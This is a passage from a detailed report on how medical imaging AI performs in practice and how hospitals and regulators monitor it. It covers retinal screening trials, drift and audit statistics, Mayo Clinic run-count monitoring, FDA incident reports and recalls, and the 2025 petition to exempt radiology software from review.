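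The two hospitals used the same model of camera. The main difference in procedure was that Atlanta gave every patient eye drops to widen the pupils, while Seattle did not routinely use them. Atlanta also trained its technicians extensively and had them retake poor photographs. The graders could not grade the images from 2.5% of visits in Atlanta and 16.2% in Seattle.

Lee and colleagues report that the products did better overall in Atlanta. When a product cleared a patient there, it was right 91% to 98% of the time, compared with 78% to 91% in Seattle. But when it referred a patient, it was right only 25% to 39% of the time in Atlanta, compared with 42% to 63% in Seattle. They attribute this partly to more retinopathy in Seattle, but the rates were similar, at about 14% of visits there and 12% in Atlanta. Their counts suggest that Seattle had twice as many patients to refer because it had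 so many photographs that nobody could grade. A hospital comparing these products would therefore also be measuring the quality of its own photographs.

The patients differed too. About half of those in Atlanta were African American, compared with 12% in Seattle. The pigment at the back of the eye varies between ethnic groups and can affect the photograph. The comparison can't separate the effect of pigment from the effect of the eye drops.

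A buyer can't use the results to choose a product, because the researchers agreed not to name the companies. That may have been the only way to get five companies to take part. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) gives results by name for eight products, though 25 companies were invited. The study used 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, where staff widen every patient's pupils.

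The London results were much better for the most serious disease. Each of the eight products flagged at least 95.8% of proliferative cases. Sensitivity for all retinopathy that needed referral, under the looser English definition, ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The products may have improved since the American test, and the London photographs were probably better, but it's hard to say how much each contributed to the difference.

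False-alarm rates still varied widely between products. Among patients with no retinopathy, one product flagged 4.3% and another 61.4%. A single product's rate could also differ by as much as 44 percentage points between groups of patients. Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the software to decide which patients' images a human should grade, so a false alarm would add to a grader's work but would not send the patient to hospital. However, a service that bought a product with a high false-alarm rate would save little grading work.

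### Google's retinal screening in Thai clinics

Tests on stored images don't show what happens to patients whose photographs the software can't read. Google's researchers saw this in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. The results usually came back one to two weeks later. Google's system could detect diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within minutes.

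Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using the system in a study of its accuracy (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, and Google worked with the Thai health ministry.

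The developers designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality, since a model trained on good photographs might misread a bad one. It rejected more than a fifth of all photographs. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and that the trip was unnecessary. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing a photograph so the system would accept it.

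Unlike the missed cancers on the Philips machines, this failure was visible to everyone in the room, which is an advantage of rejecting bad images. But the accuracy figures for such a system usually cover only the images it accepts, and the rejections can do as much harm as the errors. Suppose 100 patients with retinopathy have one photograph each. The system rejects 21 of the photographs and detects the disease in 90% of the other 79 patients, so it misses about 8. If half of the 21 patients with rejected photographs never see the specialist, another 10 or 11 go without a diagnosis.

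A lower quality threshold would reduce wasted trips but increase misread photographs, so a developer has to choose it as carefully as the threshold for disease. The best choice depends on how far away the specialist is. The clinics could also have sent rejected photographs to the remote specialist, as they had previously done with all photographs. Atlanta's results suggest that eye drops and better training for camera operators would reduce rejections, though both take staff time, which these clinics were short of.

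The system ran on remote computers, so the internet connection caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients."

The nurses also saw advantages. Many could tell that an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was, and they hoped to learn from the system. Some wanted to use its results to support their own judgment with doctors, who, one nurse said, "don't believe us."

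*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, of whom 31.5% were referred to a specialist. Retinal specialists graded the same photographs with a sensitivity of 84.8%. The system's sensitivity was significantly higher, and its specificity was about the same. Its positive results were correct 79.2% of the time, against 75.6% for the specialists, and its negative results were correct 95.5% of the time, against 92.4%. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study.

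The system's good accuracy and the trouble in the clinics are compatible because they are different aspects of its performance. The study concludes that a large programme has to take account of local conditions and how clinics work. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, puts the share of images rejected for poor quality in Thailand at 8% to 39%. An 8% rejection rate would be a manageable nuisance, but at 39% a clinic would need a second way of screening for the rejected photographs.

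Engadget reports that after the fieldwork, Google began holding design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists at the next clinics due to receive the system. Rudnicka and colleagues invited Google to take part in the London comparison, but its system was not among the eight they tested, so it is hard to say how it compares with its competitors.

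## Monitoring records: what hospitals can see after installation

The silent trial in London revealed excess recalls within two weeks. But to find out whether software is missing disease, a hospital has to know which patients were ill. It may not learn this for months or years, and for some patients it never does. The patients it does learn about are mostly those whom someone already suspected of being ill. Hospitals therefore also rely on indirect signals, such as how often the software flags an image.

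### Forty cancers a month

Consider a breast screening programme that sees 5,000 women a month, of whom 8 in 1,000 have cancer. That makes about 40 cancers a month. If the software's sensitivity is 80%, it flags about 32 of them, but the number varies by chance even when nothing has changed. The 95% margin on one month's figure is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points, so an ordinary month can show anything from 68% to 92%.

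If a scanner upgrade lowers the sensitivity to 70%, the software will flag about 28 of the month's 40 cancers, but it would flag 28 or fewer about once a year even with nothing wrong. If the programme investigates only when the count falls to 27 or below, it will have a false alarm about every two years and still miss the drop in nearly six months out of ten. Pooling three and a half months of screening, or about 140 cancers, gives the programme an 80% chance of detecting the drop, but by then the software will have missed about 14 extra cancers. If the upgrade affects only one of four machines, that machine images only 10 cancers a month, and the monthly margin of error grows to 25 points.

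This calculation assumes that the programme learns about all 40 cancers immediately. In the UK records that Kelly and colleagues followed for 39 months, only 44% of the cancers were found at the original screen. The rest were found between screens or at the next one.

The cancers found early are also a biased sample, because women have biopsies when a radiologist recalls them, and the software influences whom the radiologist recalls. Suppose radiologists find 95% of the cancers that the software flags and 50% of those it doesn't flag. The table shows the monthly averages.

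| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity of the software | 80% | 70% |
| Flagged cancers that radiologists find | 30.4 | 26.6 |
| Unflagged cancers that radiologists find | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| All cancers found at screening | 34.4 | 32.6 |
| Sensitivity calculated from those cancers | 88% | 82% |

After the upgrade, the programme calculates a sensitivity of 82%, which is higher than the true sensitivity before the upgrade. The number of cancers found falls by fewer than two a month, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

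Outside screening, a hospital may never learn whether the AI's reading was correct. A patient with a normal chest X-ray report usually has no further test. A small collapsed lung can heal by itself, and a patient whose symptoms get worse may go to another hospital. COVID-19 was an exception, because a laboratory test could settle the diagnosis within days. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the AUC of a COVID-19 chest X-ray tool stayed at about 0.70 over the 19 weeks after installation.

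### Comparing the software with radiologists' reports

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes two kinds of model monitoring. If the hospital has correct answers to check the model against, it can raise an alarm when accuracy falls more than a set amount below the level measured before installation. Without them, it can compare the model's recent outputs with earlier ones and raise an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. The second kind is faster, but the changes it detects are not always errors.

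Many hospitals settle for treating the radiologist's report as the correct answer when they check the AI. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, comparing AI results with reports by hand was fairly common. According to The ICE Community, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI service also measures agreement between the two, using labels drawn from the reports. These comparisons can reveal a finding that the software missed and the radiologist saw, but if both missed it, the software is counted as correct.

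In its 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists offers hospitals two versions of an audit for software that detects collapsed lungs. In the simple version, staff collect the X-rays that the software flagged and check whether the flags were right. This cannot reveal missed cases, and the share of flags that are right can rise as the software misses more. For example, about 1 flag in 15 is right for the hypothetical mammography model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If its scores drift down until sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 95%, about 1 flag in 9 is right, but the model misses twice as many cancers. In the more thorough version, staff search all the reports for collapsed lungs, including reports on X-rays that the software did not flag.

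Agreement becomes harder to interpret once radiologists can see the software's output. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring platform with two marketed chest X-ray products at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, using stored images. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. At one trust, agreement stayed at about 72%. At the other, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%, although no single reader's record passed the study's limit for a confirmed change.

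The researchers had no correct diagnoses to compare with, so they could not tell whether agreement rose because the readers had learned when to trust the software or because they had stopped checking it. Agreement could also have risen because the software improved. A hospital can avoid some of this confusion by recording the radiologist's opinion on a sample of images before showing the software's output.

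The comparison can also go wrong if the hospital's mix of patients changes but its audit sample does not. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, describe a hospital where 90% of patients are men and each monthly audit checks 90 men and 10 women. Suppose the software is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The audit finds an error rate of 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but an audit of 90 men and 10 women will still find 9.2%.

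### Counting flags

A hospital can count how many images the AI flags each day without waiting for diagnoses. This count would have quickly revealed the threshold problems in London and Grampian, and the Royal College suggests using it to watch for changes between full audits. According to the College's guidance, a clinical team noticed the problem with the Grampian upgrade while using the software, but the researchers found it in stored mammograms.

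Counting flags is a poor way to detect a fall in sensitivity when the disease is rare, because even a large fall hardly changes the number of flags. The count can also change while the software is working properly, for example because patients are sicker or older than before.

Luis and colleagues tried to allow for such changes with a running total. For each finding, a formula uses the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the software is to flag the image. Each result then raises the total if it fits doubled odds of a flag better than unchanged odds, and lowers it if it fits worse. If the expected chance of a flag is 10%, a flag adds ln(2/1.1), about 0.60, and no flag subtracts ln(1.1), about 0.10. The total tends to fall while flags are as common as expected and to rise if their odds have doubled. When the total crosses a limit, the platform raises an alarm. A second total checks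 for halved odds.

At the one trust with usable data, the charts raised alarms for three findings from one product and one finding from the other. The researchers set each chart's false-alarm rate at about 5% and ran many charts, so some alarms may be due to chance. They also did not check whether the software was wrong when an alarm sounded. The other trust had no chart results because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them. Interval cancers take a year or more to appear, so a hospital that deletes its records this quickly could not use them to investigate a missed cancer. Several researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that makes the platform.

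### Watching the images for change

Hospitals can also look for changes in the images before those changes affect the results. SIIM's *Effective Strategies for Post Production Monitoring of AI Algorithms in Radiology* describes a team that charts the mean, median and spread of image brightness over time. A sudden jump suggests that a scanner or its settings have changed. More elaborate methods use a neural network to summarise each image as a list of numbers and compare recent lists with older ones.

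Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 to test such a method. They had 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a research model that predicted 14 findings. They compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. They reduced each image to 512 numbers, appended the model's 14 outputs, and measured the distance between the two sets. They then shuffled the images between the sets many times to measure how often chance alone produced a distance as large.

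The model's average AUC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived, so tracking performance alone would have missed a large change in the patients. The test on images and outputs detected both that change and the end of the first wave, each after a delay.

But the experiment doesn't show that the image test detected a decline in the model's performance that AUC missed. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the model may still have detected fluid or an enlarged heart as well as before. Its problem was that it had no label for a new disease that many patients now had, which the flat AUC did not show. Radiologists could already see the change, so the late alarm would have been of little use to them. The method would be more useful for a change that people do not notice.

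Averaging over 14 findings also hid smaller changes. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, the averages moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings moved more. The individual scores were noisy, so a hospital that monitored all of them would have to investigate many chance variations.

The image test needed a lot of data in these artificial experiments. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected the change when the researchers replaced 5% of one set with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the patients were over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. When they used images of men instead, they had to replace 40%, and with only 500 images the test never detected the change. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

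*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitoring alarms mean a model is doing worse. The researchers altered the internal features of two public chest X-ray models only in ways the last layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same apart from rounding. An alarm based on the features sounded in all six tests, while one based on the outputs sounded in none. A hospital relying on the feature-based alarm could have spent days investigating a change that affected no patient's result.

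They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or darkening them. The feature alarm sounded in 97% of the tests and the output alarm in 52%. A shift in the average output best predicted how much less accurate the model's probabilities became, while a feature-based measure best predicted the loss of AUC. In 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration, the probabilities matched the frequency of disease better after the alteration.

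The models were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75, and the alterations were artificial. But in two further models with AUCs of about 0.77, features also changed without affecting the outputs. An image alarm is therefore best used, as Kore and colleagues propose, to decide when to pay experts to label a new sample so that accuracy can be measured again.

A hospital can sometimes get an earlier warning from the information stored with each image. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has an alert for images from scanner models that have not appeared in its data before. In Grampian, the stored information included each mammography machine's software version, so a similar alert could have flagged the first image after an upgrade. Staff would then have known when to check the AI's results, though the alert could not have shown whether the upgrade had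 affected them.

### Using a second model as a check

A hospital can also run two models on the same images and look at the cases where their results differ. The Royal College describes such an audit after an update to software that measures lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. The old and new versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison did not require diagnoses, but it could not show which version was right.

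Two models can also miss the same cases. Suppose each model misses 10 of 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, the second model will catch about 9 of the 10 that the first missed, and those 9 will show up as disagreements. If both models learned from the same public X-rays and miss the same faint cancers, they won't disagree on any of the 10. The chest-drain shortcut could go unnoticed in this way, because a second model trained on similar data might also rely on drains.

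The second model can instead try to predict when the first is wrong. Badea and colleagues built error-predicting models from the outputs of their chest X-ray models, but the predictions explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images. They warn that this was a weak version of the method. They also cite a study that used a group of models to monitor software that detects bleeding in the brain.

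### Run counts at the Mayo Clinic

The simplest signal is whether the software is running. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms its own staff developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, measure them or process images, and do not look for disease.

Two of the algorithms fell to zero runs a week. The first, which maps nerve fibres in MRI scans, stopped running because staff had changed the text description attached to the scans and the routing software no longer recognised them. The second, which outlines organs for planning prostate radiotherapy, stopped receiving images after changes to the hospital's computer systems. The team noticed both failures from a weekly email of run counts and from charts. They repaired the routing for the first algorithm and retired the second because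 another model could do the same task.

These were infrastructure failures, the easiest kind to count because the algorithms produced no output. If either algorithm had kept running but drawn the wrong outlines, its run count would have looked normal. Even so, the team released its first algorithm in 2019 and began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often alerted the team to missing results, which had already delayed their reports.

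A week with no runs is only informative for software that runs often. The nerve-fibre algorithm averages 29 runs a week, so a week with none clearly indicates a fault. Another of Mayo's algorithms averages 3 runs a week, and if its cases arrive at random, it will have two or three weeks a year with no runs even when nothing is wrong.

The number of runs also does not show whether anyone uses the results, since many algorithms start automatically when a suitable scan arrives. For four algorithms, Mayo counts how often radiologists accept or reject an output. One week this count jumped for an algorithm that measures body composition, because a new user who wanted the kidney stone results had been clicking on the body composition results by mistake. The team changed its training materials.

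Crashes are visible too, but their cause can be hard to find. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail more often during 2024. Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. At the annual review, the team compared the cases and traced the crashes to very large images with thin slices, which often came from a new type of CT scanner. Without the AI's outline, the specialists' median time per case rose from 19 minutes to 44. The running average of failures had stayed below 5% while the monthly rate climbed, so anyone who watched only the average could have missed the trend.

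Mayo relies mainly on staff to report wrong outputs. It has better records for three algorithms, because specialists correct the outlines before use and the hospital saves the corrections. This gives it a correct answer for each case as part of routine work. Routine work doesn't provide the same check for cancer detection, because a radiologist who misses the same tumour as the algorithm has nothing to correct.

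### How many hospitals monitor, and how

The main US figures come from an American Hospital Association survey, analysed for the federal government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Healthcare Dive reports that 79% of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored it after installation, and 82% checked its accuracy. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also used the 2024 survey but put the share that monitored at 58.1%.

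The two analyses probably used different cutoffs for counting a hospital as monitoring its models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's models had been evaluated on local data. The higher figure may include hospitals that monitored only a few models, while the lower one may include only those that monitored most or all.

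Both figures are self-reported, and they don't show what the monitoring involved. A hospital that only counts how often a model runs could give the same answer as one that traces every missed cancer. Some hospitals also seem to know little about their models. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

The questions covered predictive models in general, many of which estimate risks such as sepsis from health records, so the rate for imaging software could be higher or lower. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used AI to help interpret medical images. Ten participants in the interview study of radiology departments were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects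 were still in early testing.

In guidance published in March 2026, the United Kingdom's Royal College asks each department to name a person responsible for monitoring and to keep a list of its AI products with their current versions. UK regulations already require such a list for software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. Under the guidance, the department should then monitor whether staff use the software as intended, whether it processes all the images it should, and whether its findings are accurate.

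To check accuracy, the Royal College prefers comparing the AI's results with pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but it accepts radiologists' reports or later scans. It also asks departments to track disagreements between AI and radiologists, compare results across scanners, and be especially alert after a change to a scanner or any software. If performance changes, they should contact the vendor, which may need to adjust or retrain the model. Manufacturers have separate legal duties to monitor their products.

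The guidance leaves sample sizes and alarm limits to each hospital. In its example, the rate of disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% in one audit to 8% in the next, and the department investigates. Each audit would need about 320 cases to detect a rise of that size reliably. With 50 cases, the department would expect one or two disagreements in the first audit and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Royal College notes that some NHS trusts lack the tools to search reports automatically and suggests that they review a smaller number by hand. A smaller audit will miss changes that a larger one would detect, although the College describes it as equivalent assurance on a smaller scale.

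### When nobody else reads the image

Monitoring is hardest for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. Radiologists still read the X-rays it flags, so the hospital can measure false alarms. But to measure misses, the hospital needs something like the random re-reading of cleared X-rays that Nash and colleagues propose.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 4,000 are abnormal. Software with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity clears 3,000 normal X-rays and 40 abnormal ones. If radiologists re-read 5% of these, about 150 X-rays, they can expect to find 2 mistakes. If sensitivity falls to 98%, the software will miss 80 abnormal X-rays a month instead of 40, but the sample will contain only about 4 of them. The hospital would need to re-read nearly 800 cleared X-rays for an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take five months at this rate. Re-reading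 a quarter of the cleared X-rays would shorten this to one month, but would use up a quarter of the reading time the software was meant to save.

Nash and colleagues also suggest that trainee radiologists could re-read cleared X-rays, since they need practice at recognising normal images. That would make a larger sample practical, although a senior radiologist would have to check the apparent mistakes. The hospital would also have to define "normal" precisely. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition and that studies differ in how they treat minor or long-standing changes. If the software ignores a harmless old scar and the auditor counts it as abnormal, a few such cases could outnumber the real mistakes in the sample.

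Re-reading the cleared X-rays with scores closest to the threshold would probably find more mistakes for the same effort. But that sample would leave out any diseased X-ray that the software had scored as clearly normal, so the hospital would still need some random checks.

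## Incident reports, recalls and regulators' decisions

A hospital that discovers a problem with its software can tell the manufacturer and the regulator, who can then warn other hospitals. In the United States, these reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Very few of them concern software that looks for disease in medical images, either because the software rarely causes harm or because its mistakes rarely lead to a report.

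### How a mistake becomes a report

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must by law report certain events, and clinicians can report voluntarily. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or 5 if it has to act immediately to protect the public.

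Suppose that software fails to mark a small lung tumour on an X-ray, and the radiologist misses it too. A year later the patient has symptoms, and a CT scan shows the tumour. The FDA receives no report unless someone goes back to the old X-ray, sees that the tumour was already visible, finds out what the software showed at the time and decides that it malfunctioned. The manufacturer could reasonably disagree, because software with 90% sensitivity misses one tumour in ten when it is working as intended.

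Some faults do not show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The error is clear across the group, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with a score of 80% has nothing to report, because one in five patients with that score would be healthy even if the software were accurate.

A false negative from 2019 did reach the database. HeartFlow, a company that analyses heart scans, had returned a negative result for a patient. The error came to light because the patient later developed serious chest pain and a CT scan contradicted the result. Doctors referred the patient for an urgent heart procedure. The company reported an injury, although it concluded that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

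### Reports filed and harm shown

Babic and colleagues matched 943 incident reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 AI devices in all specialties. Two non-imaging products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-sugar meter, account for 594 of the reports (63%). Only two reports concern software that flags urgent scans, and none fall under the product codes for software that marks or scores suspicious findings. They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their table add up to 82%.

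None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date, so they would be of little use for spotting a cluster of failures after a scanner upgrade. Two reports recorded deaths, and in both the person who filed the report did not blame the device.

A Reuters investigation found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, February 2026). At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, since the list includes whole scanners and heart monitors.

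The most serious case in the investigation involved TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the three years or so before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 in the four years afterwards. According to the later reports, at least 10 people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury.

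The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that AI made the operations more dangerous. Surgeons may have used TruDi much more often after 2021, and Reuters does not give the number of operations. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

The same investigation included an imaging case that is closer to a silent failure. A 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound scans during pregnancy, was labelling parts of the fetus wrongly. The report described no patient harm, and the owner, Samsung Medison, said it did not indicate a safety issue. Someone could report this fault because a wrong label is visible on the screen.

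In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) cite an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm and 4% a near miss. They conclude that such reports show AI devices can be involved in injuries, but not how often, and that the reports rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

### Recalls

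A recall can be either a withdrawal from the market or a correction, such as a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm those numbers. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 113 recalls affecting 40 of 691 devices. In both studies, about 6% of the devices had been recalled.

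Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure describes the timing of recalls and doesn't show that companies recall AI devices twice as often. Many of the AI devices were new, so there had been little time for late recalls. The researchers acknowledge the short follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

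Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the study. The table's figures for other specialties are sums of the published counts.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 692 | 30 (4.3%) |
| Other specialties | 211 | 13 (6.2%) |
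| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No such study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of those with one. Lee and colleagues found a similar link. After they adjusted for specialty, type of company and year of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. They did not adjust for whether the device included hardware, and a CT scanner with built-in AI has many more parts that can fail than software alone. If such machines are also more likely to reach the market without clinical studies, they could account for much of the link.

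Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware. For a typical imaging machine with AI and no reported safety problems, they estimate that the risk of recall within a year is 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. They describe missing study information as one of the most significant factors, but the range around their estimate of a 39% higher risk for devices missing this information includes no increase. There are good reasons to require clinical studies, but these recall figures add only weak support.

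The stated reasons for recalls also have little to do with missed disease. Lin and colleagues' examples include weak batteries, flipped images, scanner noise that could damage hearing, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. One device had low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 42% of 162 recalls to software design, a category that could cover anything from a display fault to a badly trained model. None of the 42 root causes in the paper's table refers specifically to a model that does worse on new scanners or patients.

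### The 2022 letter on stroke software

Software can contribute to harm without malfunctioning if doctors use it for something it was not designed to do. In April 2022 the FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, about triage software that looks for a blocked large artery in the brain. The agency wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software was for. Makers of such software include Viz.ai and RapidAI, according to Fierce Biotech.

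The FDA had cleared these products only for triage, with a doctor still reading every scan. It reminded providers that a scan without an alert could still show a blocked artery, because the software might have missed the blockage or might not be designed to check that artery. A doctor who takes the absence of an alert as an all-clear is using the software as a diagnostic test. The FDA warned that this could lead to missed diagnoses, injury or death.

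The letter describes no individual cases and gives no count of injuries, so it is evidence that the FDA saw a risk, not that patients were harmed. The agency said it was working with manufacturers to inform providers. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* reports that the agency repeated the reminder in July 2023, with the same recommendations, after a study it had funded was published.

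This kind of misuse may be common among AI devices. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than for any other type of problem. User error can trigger a mandatory report if it contributes to a serious injury, but a doctor who does not know that the software skips certain arteries is unlikely to recognise the error.

### The petition to skip review

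In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review: software that marks suspicious findings, scores them, does both, or flags urgent scans (Federal Register, 2025). A manufacturer would qualify if it already had a 510(k) clearance for a similar product. A clearance for any of the first three types would count for all three, but software that flags urgent scans would need an earlier clearance of the same type. A company with one cleared product for marking suspicious findings on mammograms could therefore have started selling lung nodule diagnosis software without FDA review.

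The existing rules on testing would still apply, but the FDA would no longer check the test results before sale. In return, the manufacturer would have to monitor the product after sale, make the product's results exportable and sell it only to sites that train their users.

According to Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the main argument for the change is that manufacturers offer US hospitals fewer AI functions than they offer elsewhere because each new function needs a separate clearance. The petitioners considered this process badly suited to fast-changing software. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) stressed that the petition did not ask for blanket deregulation. Monitoring could also catch problems that no test before sale would reveal, such as the effect of the scanner upgrade in Grampian.

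The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It argued that failures in radiology AI may be silent and that monitoring after sale is too underdeveloped to replace review. But it agreed with the petitioners that current rules make it hard to update a model when conditions change. It wanted the FDA to require manufacturers to plan for such updates and to let vendors and users report changes in performance.

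The American College of Radiology took a less definite position. ACR (2026) reported its members' concern that hospitals would have to check the software themselves without being paid for it, and that small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. The public would also lose the 510(k) summaries, its main source of information about these products. If the FDA granted the exemption, the college wanted the agency to require public summaries of each product and participation in an independent national registry that compares performance between sites.

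The FDA had to answer within 180 days, or the law would have treated the petition as granted. It refused the petition on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. In its 16-page letter, which Carey quotes at length, the FDA said that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop and test a different product properly. The agency had looked back at every application cleared under one product code over several years, and reported that it had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these applications came from manufacturers that already had an authorised product of this kind.

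This is good evidence that experience does not guarantee adequate testing. It does not show how many of the products would have harmed patients, because a hold may only mean that the FDA wanted better data. The FDA also objected that manufacturers would themselves decide how much monitoring each product needed, and that the petition gave it no way to evaluate their plans.

The FDA recommended predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a product and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This could make it easier to adapt software to a new scanner, but a company would still need review to sell an entirely new product.

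Reviewing devices before sale also requires enough qualified staff. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a unit that helped assess imaging devices had left after job cuts in early 2025. The health department said the FDA was still applying the same standards and was recruiting.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes most medical AI that needs an outside body's approval before sale. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and monitor the product after sale. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee the software. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their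 own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI.

European device law requires manufacturers to issue safety notices when they correct a product. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries and found 179 such notices, covering 39 of the 903 AI devices in their study. Like US recalls, these notices appear only after someone finds a problem.

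### How little a low count can reveal

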